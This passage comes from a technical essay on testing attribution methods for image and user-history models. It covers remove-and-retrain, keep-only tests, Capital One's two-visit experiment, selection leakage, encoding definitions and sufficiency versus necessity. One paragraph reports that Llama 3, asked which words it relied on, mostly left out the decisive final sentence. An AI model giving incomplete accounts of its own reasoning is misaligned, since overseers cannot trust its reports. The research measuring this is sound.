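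Retraining also showed that some rankings were weak. Accuracy was still 68.2% after removing the 90% of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest, so random removal did more damage. Plain gradients also did worse than random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both combine gradients from several noisy copies of each image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

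Hooker and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, as "keep and retrain", by keeping the top pixels and replacing the rest. Removing the top 90% leaves the bottom 10%, so their ImageNet figures allow a comparison between networks trained on the best-ranked and worst-ranked tenth of the pixels:

| Ranking | Accuracy from the top 10% | Accuracy from the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60% | 63.53% |
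| Plain gradients | 67.63% | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 70.38% | 68.20% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 63.25% | 11.09% |
| VarGrad | 53.38% | 10.41% |

Keeping only the 10% of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranks highest preserves most of the accuracy, but keeping the 10% it ranks lowest does almost as well, so the first result alone makes the ranking look better than it is. VarGrad has the worst top-10% result, yet its bottom 10% is nearly useless, so its ranking did separate informative pixels from uninformative ones. Hooker and colleagues conclude that keeping pixels is a much weaker way to tell rankings apart than removing them.

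Models retrained on only the top or bottom tenth of pixels, as ranked by Integrated Gradients, both did better than one retrained on a random tenth. This may be partly due to selection leakage, in which the pattern of kept pixels itself reveals something about the picture.

### A good score without a faithful ranking

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that a ranking can score better on ROAR while containing less information about the original model. In the paper's example, two inputs are independent coin flips and the outcome always equals the first. The model's most important input is equally likely to be either one, and a faithful ranking puts that input on top. Removing the top input therefore destroys the information about the outcome only half the time. A ranking that always puts the first input on top destroys it every time and scores better, even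 though the ranking doesn't depend on which input matters most to the model.

They found the same problem with real attribution methods. Blurring an attribution map can't add information about the model, but it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Song and colleagues trace this to the shape of the removed area. When they blanked half of each image in a collection of bird photographs, a retrained network identified 71% of the birds if the blank pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% if they formed a single block. A network can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels. The same may be true of user histories, since a model can probably make up for five missing visits more easily if they are spread over a year than if they all fall in the week before an application.

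A retrained keep-only test has the same weakness. A rule that always keeps the visit most predictive of applications across all customers may beat a faithful ranking, even though the rule uses nothing from the model. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly argues that ROAR mainly indicates whether a method finds the key features of the dataset, because it measures a series of retrained models.

Redundant inputs also make retraining results harder to interpret. Hooker and colleagues warn that ROAR is unsuitable for a rule such as "A or D" when the two inputs carry the same information, unless the analyst recomputes the ranking after each round of training. They consider recomputing unnecessary for deep networks, which let every input contribute. However, a network trained without Ana's visit 3 can still use visit 4 instead, so a small drop in accuracy after retraining doesn't show that the original network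 made little use of visit 3.

### Capital One's two-visit model

The Capital One study tested visits by retraining. Katariya and colleagues scored each visit by its attention weight, averaged over all heads and layers, and by Grad-SAM. They then averaged the two scores. They cite Wu and colleagues' tracing method for the attention score, but the calculation they describe is a plain average that does not trace the weights from layer to layer. Both scores are unsigned. Attention-based rankings had a mixed record in the later Capital One benchmark.

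They compared the resulting models with their best model for predicting product take-up and rounded the differences to whole percentages:

| Visits | AUROC relative to the best model |
|---|---|
| Most important | −4% |
| Second most important | −5% |
| Both | −2% |

The results are hard to reconcile with removing visits, even though the section is titled "Visit Ablation" and an ablation normally means taking something out. Under that reading, removing the top visit reduced performance by 4%, removing the second reduced it by 5%, and removing both reduced it by only 2%. A model trained without both visits has less information than one trained without only one of them, so it should not do better, apart from noise in training. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because the unrounded losses would be at most 2.5% for both visits and at least 3.5% for one.

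The figures make sense as keep-only results. The top visit alone does slightly better than the second alone, and the two together do better than either. The caption fits this reading, since it describes a model "trained with important touch points". So does Katariya and colleagues' conclusion that a few touch points can predict about as well as the whole sequence.

The −2% therefore measures how well a new model predicts from two selected visits. Katariya and colleagues did not run the best model on those visits alone, so the figure does not show how closely that model would reproduce its original predictions.

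### Details missing from the paper

The most important omission is that Katariya and colleagues report no results for two random visits or for the two most recent ones. Without these baselines, the −2% does not show whether the ranking helped.

Keeping the most recent events is a strong alternative to selecting events by attribution. The two-visit experiment combined two attribution methods, Grad-SAM and attention tracing. In the history-shortening study by Pandey and colleagues, both scored lower than recency with SASRec on MovieLens-1M. The area under the retention curve was 0.90 for Grad-SAM and 0.78 for attention tracing, against 0.97 for the most recent events. Those tests used frozen models, so they do not predict the result for bank visits after retraining.

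Retraining on the two lowest-ranked visits would be another useful comparison, because the lowest-ranked pixels did well in some of the ImageNet tests. The second-ranked visit already does nearly as well as the first, but rounding means the true gap between their losses could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly two percentage points.

The number of visits each customer makes also matters. Katariya and colleagues report more than 30 million user sequences and more than a billion interactions, or very roughly 33 interactions per sequence. If a typical visit contained ten interactions, the average customer would have made only three or four visits, and a model given two of them would have more than half of the history. The paper does not give the distribution of visits per customer, so two visits may be a small part of a typical history or most of it.

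The paper has no error bars for these results, but this is probably a smaller problem. Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Scaling Laws of CTR Model for Online Performance Improvement*, trained a click model three times on 1.2 billion records from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. The standard deviation of AUROC between runs was less than 0.0005, far smaller than a 2% difference. Capital One's dataset is also large, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between −4% and −2%, though it could easily explain the gap between −4% and −5%.

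Katariya and colleagues do not give the absolute AUROC of any model either. A 2% relative loss could leave a model at 0.931, down from 0.95, where it still separates applicants from other customers very well, or at 0.588, down from 0.60, where it does little better than guessing.

They also do not say whether the two-visit model still received the static context and the 768-number summary of three years of other activity, which their network adds after processing the visits. The visits may also carry information beyond the clicks, because the network combines the embeddings of clicked items with a summary of the customer's other recent activity, such as payments and transfers.

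### A model with no visits

To measure how much the visits contribute, Katariya and colleagues could train a model on the static context and the three-year summary alone, with no visits. The share of the visits' contribution that two visits recover would then be

(AUROC with two visits − AUROC with none) / (AUROC with all visits − AUROC with none)

Suppose the best model has an AUROC of 0.90, so that the two-visit model, at 2% less, has 0.882. The share depends heavily on the result without any visits:

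| AUROC with no visits | Gain from all visits | Gain from two visits | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.200 | 0.182 | 91% |
| 0.80 | 0.100 | 0.082 | 82% |
| 0.87 | 0.030 | 0.012 | 40% |

The published −2% is consistent with both the first case and the last. In the first, two visits provide nearly everything that the full visit history adds. In the last, most of the performance comes from the static context, and the two visits recover less than half of what the full history adds.

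Capital One's earlier model, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), can't serve as this control because it uses the visits in summarised form. Its inputs include counts of logins and product-page visits over the previous 7, 14 and 30 days.

An empty history also removes the number of visits, which may itself predict applications because active customers probably apply more often. A second control could keep that number but change the contents, by giving each customer the visits of another customer who made equally many. *Learning to Rank Explanations for Recommendation with Language Models* (2026) uses both kinds of control on a recommender. One test removes the user's history, and another substitutes the history of a different user with the same number of past interactions.

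A fuller version of the Capital One experiment would train six models with the same static context. One would use all visits, one would use none, and the other four would use two visits each: the two ranked most important, the two most recent, two chosen at random, and the two ranked least important. Training each model several times would provide error bars.

### Long windows and small selections

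The same paper contains a result that seems to contradict the success of the two-visit model. Katariya and colleagues varied the context window, which is the length of history the model receives, and measured log loss:

| Context window | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1135 |
| 5 | 0.0844 |
| 50 | 0.0478 |
| 120 | 0.0439 |

Log loss is almost twice as high with a window of 5 events as with 120. Katariya and colleagues conclude that long-range dependencies are prominent in financial services. The need for 120 events may seem odd if two visits are nearly enough.

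The units may be part of the explanation. Katariya and colleagues define a history as a sequence of items, such as an offer that the customer saw or clicked, and a single visit can contain several. If the window counts items, two visits may contain more information than a window of 5. The measures also differ, since log loss depends on the predicted probabilities and AUROC depends only on their order.

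The more interesting explanation is that the important events occur at different points in different customers' histories. A window contains only the latest events, while an attribution method can select events from anywhere in the history. In the A-B-C example, Ana's last two visits are a balance check and the banner click, C. If the balance check contributes nothing, a window of two gives a score of 0.2, whereas her first visit to the comparison page and the banner click together give the full 0.8. A window of three would also give 0.8, because it includes her second visit to the comparison page. A customer who compared cards 40 visits ago would need a much longer window.

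Suppose each customer has exactly one event that matters, and it is equally likely to be at any of the last 120 positions. A window of 5 includes it for 4% of customers, a window of 50 for 42%, and a window of 120 for everyone. The model needs the long window even though one event per customer would be enough.

Capital One's figures suggest that useful events are more concentrated in the recent past than that. Widening the window from 1 to 5 achieves 42% of the improvement gained by widening it to 120, and widening it to 50 achieves 94%. But many small contributions from ordinary events could produce the same curve, so it does not show that each customer has a few decisive events. A log loss for the two-visit model would help decide between these explanations, because the selected visits could then be compared directly with the windows.

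The window results also give indirect evidence about the missing control. Katariya and colleagues list the model without the three-year summary separately, which suggests that the short-window models kept the summary. If so, the static context plus a single item gives much worse probabilities than the full history. The static context is then less likely to account for nearly all of the predictive performance, although the AUROC without any visits could still be high.

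Choosing the best two visits requires the whole history, because the full-history model must process the entire sequence before attention weights or Grad-SAM scores can be computed. A bank that used the two-visit model would therefore still have to store the long history and run the larger model on it, at least whenever it updated the selection.

### Retrieval from long histories

Click models, which predict whether a user will click on an item, offer further evidence that a long history can be useful even when each prediction needs only part of it. *Search-based User Interest Modeling with Lifelong Sequential Behavior Data* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a system at Alibaba that handles histories of up to 54,000 events. For each advertisement it might show, the system searches the user's history and keeps at most a few hundred relevant events. A second network then applies attention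 to those events and the time since each one.

*R2LED* (2026) gives the general form of this two-stage design:

M = Retrieve(q, S; K), with K much smaller than L

ŷ = g(u, v, M)

S is the full history of L events. The search query q is usually the candidate item, and M contains the K events that the search returns. The model g predicts the click from the user u, the candidate v and M, so it does not receive the rest of the history.

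Qi and colleagues tried one search that keeps events from the same product category as the candidate and another that compares learned embeddings. The embedding search was slightly more accurate, but most of the events it found were in the candidate's category, so Alibaba deployed the simpler category search. To make it fast enough, engineers sorted every user's events by category in advance, in an index of up to 22 terabytes. The system raised the click-through rate by 7.1%.

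The relevant events depend on the candidate advertisement. If it is for running shoes, the search returns the user's earlier clicks on shoes, and if it is for a tent, the search returns clicks on camping equipment. Each prediction uses a small part of the history, but the company has to keep the full history because it does not know which advertisement will come next. A bank that offers credit cards, loans and savings accounts may be in a similar position.

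Retrieval models resemble a retrained keep-only test because their second stage trains on selected events. But Alibaba selects a few hundred events, far more than two, and chooses them by their similarity to the candidate, not by their influence on a full-history model. Its results therefore do not show which events a full-history model would use.

Selecting events can lose useful information too. In the Meituan experiments by Lai and colleagues, four retrieval models that searched 1,000 events had AUROCs between 0.7020 and 0.7028. Their own model, which applies attention to every event it receives, reached 0.7098 with only 100 events and 0.7135 with 1,000. They suggest that retrieval discards valuable information, but the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of retrieval. A 2% loss would be slightly larger than the gap between the best and weakest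 models in the comparison, which was 1.9%.

### Diminishing returns to length

The step from 100 to 1,000 events in that comparison raised AUROC by 0.0037. Lai and colleagues fitted their results for different lengths to the curve

AUROC(L) = E − A / L^β

where L is the number of events, A and β determine how quickly the gains shrink, and E is the ceiling, which they put at about 0.72. At that ceiling, going from 100 to 1,000 events closes roughly a third of the remaining gap. The curve never becomes completely flat, but each further gain of the same size requires many more events.

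Other companies' results are broadly similar. *COFFEE* (Roychowdhury, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied history length in a Meta advertising model from 200 to 2,000 events and found that the gains slowed beyond 1,000. In *Action-On-Item Preference Flow* (2026), using 40 events instead of 10 raised the share of news recommendations with the right article in the top ten from 27.8% to 28.6%, a difference of four of the 500 histories tested.

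But gains can continue well past 1,000 events. *SlimPer* (2026) compares a new model on Meta's Reels video feed with an older one that uses 2,000 events. The new model's error in predicting whether a user will share a video was 0.51% lower than the older model's when it used 2,000 events, and 0.80% lower when it used 5,000. The longer history also slowed the new model down. With 2,000 events it handled 11% more requests per second than the older model, but with 5,000 it handled 10% fewer.

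These curves are averages, so they can't show how many users benefit from a longer history. Older events might improve every prediction slightly, or they might be decisive for one user in a hundred and irrelevant to the rest. In the second case, a model with a short window would perform almost as well on average but fail badly for those few users.

Additional events can also make predictions worse. *Generative Long-term User Interest Modeling for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2026) describes this effect in retrieval, where more events help at first because they cover more of a user's interests, but too many add noise. In *Unleashing the Potential of Sparse Attention on Long-term Behaviors for CTR Prediction* (2026), Lai, Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in histories of 1,024 events. A model that compared all pairs of events had an AUROC of 0.7051, while a version that made far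 fewer comparisons reached 0.7083. They attribute the difference to noise in long histories.

The more selective version still used the older events. It divided each history into blocks at the longest pauses between events and gave the model a compressed summary of every block. When the researchers removed the part of the network that uses those summaries, AUROC fell to 0.7023. The model did better when it attended individually to fewer events, but its performance still depended on information from the rest of the history.

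## When the choice of events gives away the answer

In a keep-only test, the model receives only a few events, but the procedure that selects them uses the whole history, often the model's prediction, and sometimes the true outcome. The choice of events can therefore reveal the answer, regardless of what the events contain. This problem, called selection leakage, can make a few events look sufficient when their contents provide no evidence for the prediction.

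### A login and a product page

Suppose a bank has 1,000 customers, each with three events: a login, a visit to a product page and a card payment. Only the payment helps predict who will apply for a travel card, because the logins are all alike and so are the page visits. Of the 500 customers who paid abroad, 450 apply, and of the 500 who paid at home, 50 apply. The full-history model gives the first group a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1.

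The applicant has the higher score in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs of one applicant and one non-applicant. The scores are equal in another 18%, and ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

Now suppose a ranking keeps only the product page visit for customers the model predicts will apply, and only the login for everyone else. In these one-event histories, 90% of customers with a page visit apply, compared with 10% of those with a login. A new model trained on the histories learns this difference and also has an AUROC of 0.90, even though every customer originally had both events.

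The leak can also be partial. Suppose the ranking follows this pattern for 80% of customers and picks one of the two events by coin flip for the rest. Then 405 of the 450 applicants who paid abroad keep the page visit, as do 5 of the 50 who paid at home. In total, 82% of applicants keep it, and the same calculation gives 18% for non-applicants. The AUROC is 0.82² + 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.82.

| How the ranking picks the one event | AUROC after retraining |
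|---|---|
| Always the login, or always the page | 0.50 |
| Coin flip for every customer | 0.50 |
| By the model's prediction for 80%, coin flip for the rest | 0.82 |
| By the model's prediction for everyone | 0.90 |
| By the true outcome for everyone | 1.00 |

This can happen even when the attribution is correct. Suppose the model adds contributions to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)): 3 for the page visit, −3 for the login, 2.2 for a payment abroad, and −2.2 for a payment at home. The page visit and the login cancel out for every customer, so the predictions are still 0.9 and 0.1. If an analyst ranks events by how strongly they support the predicted outcome, the page visit comes first for predicted applicants and the login comes first for everyone else. The frozen model predicts 0.95 from the page visit alone and 0.05 from the login alone, so frozen scoring also produces an AUROC of 0.90.

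A choice between two events can carry only one bit, which is enough here because the full-history model gives only two different scores. A choice from a longer history can carry much more information. For example, there are 435 ways to keep two of 30 events, so the choice could in principle encode 435 different probabilities.

### Selectors that learn a code

The problem became apparent in neural networks that learn to select inputs. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced one called L2X. A selector network scores the inputs, keeps the top k and replaces the others with zeros. A predictor network then predicts the original model's output from what is left. Training adjusts both networks together to maximise the average log-probability that the predictor gives to that output. Once trained, L2X explains a prediction in one pass, whereas KernelSHAP needs thousands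 of model runs. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) describes a related method that lets the number of kept inputs differ from case to case.

When a selector and a predictor are trained together, the selector can learn to encode the answer in its choice of inputs, because training rewards whatever helps the predictor succeed. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves this for selectors that are penalized for each input they keep. If the inputs fully determine the class, and there are at least as many inputs as classes, the best solution keeps at most one input per case. The selector does the classifying, and the predictor gets the class from the position of the kept input.

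They built a probe called EVAL-X to detect such codes. It learns to predict the outcome from random subsets of the inputs, with each input having a 50% chance of being kept. Because the subsets are chosen independently of the outcome, the probe can learn only from the inputs' values, not from which inputs were kept. They also built a selector, REAL-X, whose predictor trains on random subsets in the same way. BASE-X, a control, uses the same optimisation as REAL-X but trains its selector and predictor jointly.

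On handwritten digits, a network that saw whole images reached 97.8% accuracy. The selectors did almost as well by their own predictors, but most did far worse by the probe:

| Selector | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X identified the digit from a single pixel, often in the blank background, and an accuracy of 11.4% is about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. The gap between BASE-X and REAL-X suggests that joint training is the cause. Two radiologists also ranked the selections for 50 chest X-rays by whether they gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57.

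A less obvious leak occurs when one input determines which of the others matter. In an example from Jethani and colleagues, a heart scan helps predict a patient's risk of death if the level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, but a chest X-ray is more useful if the level is normal. A selector can keep the more useful image and leave out the troponin level, because the choice of image already reveals whether the level was abnormal.

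REAL-X, L2X and INVASE were tested on three artificial datasets with 11 inputs, in which the sign of the eleventh input determines which others affect the outcome. REAL-X always selected the eleventh input, while L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%. Performance on the probe dropped much less than it did for the digits. On the first dataset, INVASE's AUROC fell only from 0.803 to 0.740, so a method can regularly omit the input that determines which others matter and still show only a modest drop.

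### Leakage through the shape of the mask

Ordinary attribution methods can leak too, without any training to select. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate what a retrained network learns from the remaining pixels from what it learns from the mask, the pattern of kept and removed positions. With C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the altered image, they write

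I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the part a test should measure, the information in the pixels once the mask is known. The second is the information in the mask itself. The last term offsets the second to the extent that the mask is hard to recover from the image. If one fixed colour fills the gaps, a network can see exactly where they are, so the last term is close to zero and nothing offsets the leak.

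Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They computed masks with eight attribution methods and trained a network on the masks, without any pixel values. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over noisy copies of each image. A network trained on the complete photographs reached 85%.

If the choice of events leaks the class, a ranking looks worse than it is in a removal test, because the retrained network can infer the class from which events are missing, and better than it is in a keep-only test.

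Rong and colleagues reduce the leak by filling each gap with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the gaps hard to find. With the fixed colour, rankings of the eight methods from removing the most important pixels first were almost unrelated to rankings from removing the least important first (correlation −0.01). With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. Frozen and retrained networks also ranked the methods more similarly, with the correlation rising from 0.15 to 0.84 for one order of removal and from 0.09 to 0.94 for the other. Because of this agreement, they recommend skipping the retraining, which cuts computing time by 99%.

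The filling works because neighbouring pixels in these photographs are similar, with a correlation of 0.89. User histories have no obvious equivalent, since averaging a balance check and a banner click does not produce an event. Deleting events and closing the gaps hides where events were removed, but the dates and types of the remaining events can still reveal which ones were selected by the ranking.

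### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn the idea into an exact condition. Let S(x) be the set of inputs that a method keeps for x, v one particular set, and a the values of the inputs in it. The selection is encoding if, for some v and a that occur,

P(Y | S(x) = v, x_v = a) ≠ P(Y | x_v = a)

The left side is the chance of the outcome when the method kept exactly these inputs, and the right side is the chance when the inputs have these values, whether or not the method kept them. In the login example, 90% of customers apply if the method kept their page visit. Every customer has a page visit, so the right side is the share of all customers who apply, which is 50%. In the 80% version, the left side is 82% and the right side is still 50%.

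Their introductory example has the same structure. A method explains pneumonia diagnoses by selecting the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it is not. Anyone who knows this rule can predict the diagnosis from which feature was selected, although neither feature has anything to do with pneumonia.

Their definition also covers the troponin case. When a selection does not encode, all of its predictive power comes from the values it shows. The simplest such selection is a rule that keeps the same inputs for everyone.

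Puli and colleagues then asked which tests detect encoding. They built images from four patches, two of which showed a colour and two a cat or dog. The colour decided which animal determined the label. They compared five selections under three scores, where higher is better:

| Selection | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the animal that determines the label | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
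| Always the bottom-right patch | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| The animal that determines the label, without the colour | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The one patch that best fits the predicted label | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| A patch whose position signals the prediction | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

Only the first two selections are free of encoding. ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, gives two of the encoding selections the same score as the best one. EVAL-X correctly ranks the best selection first, but it ranks those two above the fixed patch, which does not encode. Puli and colleagues prove that the highest possible EVAL-X score always belongs to a selection that does not encode. This guarantee is of little use when the number of inputs is limited, as it is in every keep-only test, because the limit can make that score unattainable.

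REAL-X has the same problem. When Puli and colleagues restricted it to one patch, it kept the animal that determined the label and omitted the colour in every image. Training the predictor on random subsets prevents arbitrary codes, but the selector can still leave out the input it used to make its choice.

Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is α, which they set to 20, times the information that the selection gives about the outcome beyond the kept values. In the login example, the kept values are useless, so the EVAL-X score is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The selection gives 0.37 units of information about the outcome, so STRIPE-X is −0.69 − 20 × 0.37, or about −8.1.

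They also used the score on explanations written by the language model Llama 3. Each short review used one adjective for a day and another for a film, and a final sentence either left the adjectives alone or told the reader to swap them. The prompt asked for every word that the model had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the final sentence, which determined which adjective applied. The explanations had a STRIPE-X score of −2.78, far below the −0.69 that any selection without encoding should reach on this task.

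The penalty has to be estimated with trained models, and α magnifies their errors. If only 4% of a bank's customers apply, guessing the base rate for everyone scores −0.17. An error of 0.01 in the estimated information would shift STRIPE-X by 0.2, which is more than the difference between that score and a perfect one.

### A probe trained on random subsets

In the login example, a probe that uses random subsets is trained on page visits from both applicants and non-applicants. It predicts 0.5 for either a page visit alone or a login alone, so its AUROC is 0.50, which exposes the leak.

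The 50% rate in EVAL-X would not work for long histories. With 100 events, the chance that a random subset contains two or fewer is about 4 in 10²⁷, so the probe's training data would almost never include inputs like those in a two-event test. The analyst should train the probe on random sets of the size being tested. To explain the full-history model, the training targets should be that model's predictions, not the real outcomes. Even then, the probe is a second model and may use the events differently from the full-history model.

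Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that a probe can also be fooled. They used only the predicted labels of a film-review classifier with 92.5% accuracy. For each review, they kept the ten words most typical of the predicted label in the training data. The probe, EVAL-X, reached 83.7% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.912 on those words, within the 10% drop they allowed before counting a method as caught. The probe performs well because the words are good evidence of sentiment in general, which doesn't show that the classifier relied on them.

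If the person choosing the words can query the probe, even one word is enough, because they can pick any word in the review for which the probe returns the desired label. A bank that uses one model both to search for the best events and to test them runs the same risk, even if nobody intends to cheat.

### Rules fixed in advance

The selection of events cannot give away the answer if it does not depend on the individual history. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) uses masks that are independent of both the image and its class. The information in a mask M about the class C is H(M) − H(M | C), where H measures uncertainty. For these masks the two terms are equal, so the mask contains no information about the class.

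For user histories, "keep the two most recent visits" is a rule of this kind. It works equally well for frozen scoring and retraining, but it cannot be used to test whether each customer's own top-ranked events are sufficient, because it ignores the ranking. An analyst can still use fixed or random masks to check attribution scores indirectly, by removing the same positions from every history and comparing the change in each prediction with the change the scores imply.

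### Scores computed without the label

A ranking that uses the true outcome can make a few events predict better than the full history does, as in the last row of the login table. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that this can happen with methods whose scores depend on the class being explained, such as Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and LIME. These methods can give low scores to inputs that count against that class, so the top of the ranking leaves them out. In the paper's example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, based on the full discharge note. Without the word "denies" in "denies chest pain", the chance appears to be 80%.

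They tested seven such methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge notes. On all three datasets, many of the methods that used the true label did better with a subset of the inputs than with all of them. Errors in the probe could explain part of this gain, but two methods that cannot leak the label in this way exceeded the full-input result only slightly, which suggests that leakage was the main cause.

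Using the predicted label removes this advantage on average, because the prediction adds no information to the history. But it can still make the predicted class look more certain than it is. It also does not change the login example, because that ranking never used the true outcome. A better result than the full-history model's is therefore a warning sign for only one kind of leakage. It is a weak sign, because shorter histories can also do better by containing less noise.

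One alternative is to score events for the same outcome in every case. With the log-odds model in the login example, ranking events by support for an application keeps the page visit for everyone, and the AUROC falls to 0.50. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath propose another alternative, SHAP-KL. It computes Shapley values, but scores a set of inputs by how closely the prediction from that set matches the full prediction across all classes, so contrary evidence counts too. On the heart and retinal data, SHAP-KL and similar methods did better on average than methods that use the predicted label, but they did worse on the discharge notes.

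Both alternatives help with frozen scoring, where the main danger is a one-sided choice of events. They offer less protection in retraining, because the scores still depend on the whole history and a new model may find a pattern in the choice of top-ranked events.

### Swapping the content

The most direct check is to keep the selection pattern but replace the events' content. For each customer, the analyst keeps the positions, dates and types of the selected events and fills in the other fields, such as amounts and pages, from another customer's events of the same type. If a model retrained on these histories does nearly as well as before, the replaced content contributed little.

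Dates and types can be legitimate evidence. A customer who opened the comparison page yesterday is probably more likely to apply than one who opened it last year. The analyst should therefore repeat the swap with randomly selected events and compare the results. In the login example, the swapped histories give an AUROC of 0.90 with the ranking's selection and 0.50 with a random one, so the selection accounts for the whole difference. In real data, some of the difference may arise because the ranking finds events whose dates and types are informative, so the difference is an upper limit on the leakage through these fields.

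The swap also works with a frozen model, though the mixed events may differ from its training data. A frozen model trained only on complete histories cannot have learned a code, so for frozen scoring the first thing to check is which outcome the scores were computed for.

### Published tests on user histories

The effect of leakage on published results for user histories is unknown. Katariya and colleagues retrained on visits selected with scores from the full history, and they report no check for leakage. If the selected visits had been as uninformative as those in the login example, coming within 2% of an AUROC of 0.90 would have required the selection to follow the prediction for 95.5% of customers. Under that assumption, leakage alone is unlikely to explain the result, but it could have added to whatever the two visits contributed.

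The history-shortening study by Pandey and colleagues used frozen models, so the models could not have learned during the study to infer the answer from which events were kept. But the study ranked events by their scores for the model's own top recommendation, so the kept events may favour that recommendation more strongly than the full history did.

A version of the mask-only experiment would give a first estimate for the Capital One result. It would require one more training run, using only the positions of the two selected visits in each customer's history.

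## Sufficiency, necessity and redundancy

Suppose a keep-only test shows, with no selection leakage, that two events reproduce a full-history prediction. The rest of the history may also reproduce it, which the analyst can check by removing the two events and scoring what remains. The two events are necessary if the prediction is lost, but may be redundant if it survives, because other events can produce the same prediction without them.

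DeYoung and colleagues call the result of this removal test comprehensiveness. For a set S of events from a history x, it is

comprehensiveness(S) = f(x) − f(x \ S)

where x \ S is the history without S, and f is the probability of the class that the model predicted from the full input. The sufficiency gap, f(x) − f(S), scores the events on their own instead. The name comes from the passages that people mark as grounds for an answer. If a review calls a film wonderful in three places, any one of them is sufficient evidence that the review is positive, but only all three together are comprehensive.

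In some text classifiers, the highest-ranked words scored well on one measure and badly on the other. On a fact-checking task, LIME's top words had an average comprehensiveness of 0.212 and a sufficiency gap of only 0.014. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, they had a comprehensiveness of 0.437 but a gap of 0.389. Removing these words changed the prediction a lot, but they were far from enough to reproduce it on their own. The gap is partly due to the short inputs, since the sentence pairs averaged only 16 tokens and the smallest selections contained one word or none.

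On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, even random words had a comprehensiveness of 0.000 and a gap of 0.005. The classifier probably made little use of the passage, since its F1 was 0.471, about what guessing would achieve. When a model doesn't use its input, a set of words can pass a keep-only test and have no effect in a removal test, which can be mistaken for extreme redundancy. Scoring an empty input distinguishes the two cases.

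### Four outcomes

The sufficiency test runs the model on S and the necessity test runs it on x \ S, so one result does not generally determine the other. The exception is a model that adds up a separate contribution from each event. If its score with no events is 0, then f(S) + f(x \ S) = f(x), so either result can be calculated from the other and f(x).

The examples below all have a full-history score of 0.8 and a score of 0 with no events.

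| Outcome | Example | Score from the tested event alone | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient and necessary | One decisive event: a takeover alert depends entirely on a password change | 0.8 | 0 |
| Sufficient, not necessary | Redundant events: a customer opens the same loan page twice, and the test covers one visit | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Necessary, not sufficient | Events that work only together: a login from a new device and a large transfer raise an alert only as a pair, and the test covers the login | 0 | 0 |
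| Neither | Diffuse evidence: 40 small purchases each add 0.02, and the test covers one purchase | 0.02 | 0.78 |

Adding the last two columns shows how the tested event interacts with the rest of the history. The total is 0.8 for the password change and for the small purchase, so each event's contribution adds to that of the rest of the history. It is 1.6 for the loan page, because the two visits carry the same information, and 0 for the login, which contributes nothing without the transfer.

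Sufficiency and necessity are properties of sets of events, so the result of a test can depend on how many events the set contains. The two loan-page visits are sufficient and necessary when tested together, as are the login and the transfer. Testing 20 of the 40 purchases would give 0.4 in both columns.

Whether events look redundant also depends on the scale of the score. Suppose 40 events each add 0.2 to the log-odds of an outcome that would otherwise have a probability of 0.5. The full history gives log-odds of 8, a probability of 0.9997. Any 20 of the events give log-odds of 4, which is still a probability of 0.982. On the probability scale, each half of the history looks sufficient and neither looks necessary, so the halves appear redundant even though each contributes half of the log-odds. An analyst who finds redundancy when the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1 should therefore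 repeat the tests on the log-odds.

Capital One's two-visit result comes from a test that kept only those visits, so it cannot distinguish decisive visits from redundant ones. Keeping either visit alone worked nearly as well as keeping both, which could mean that the visits are redundant or that the model relies mostly on the static context.

### History distillation

Two studies of event sequences searched directly for small sets of influential events. Both explain marked temporal point processes, models that predict when the next event will happen and what type it will be. These models give a probability density to each possible time and type, and a good one gives a high density to the events that occur.

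The earlier study, *Explainable History Distillation by Marked Temporal Point Process* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023), used only a removal condition. The researchers looked for the smallest set of past events whose removal makes a frozen model clearly worse at predicting the observed future. Trying every subset is infeasible, so they trained a second network to choose the events.

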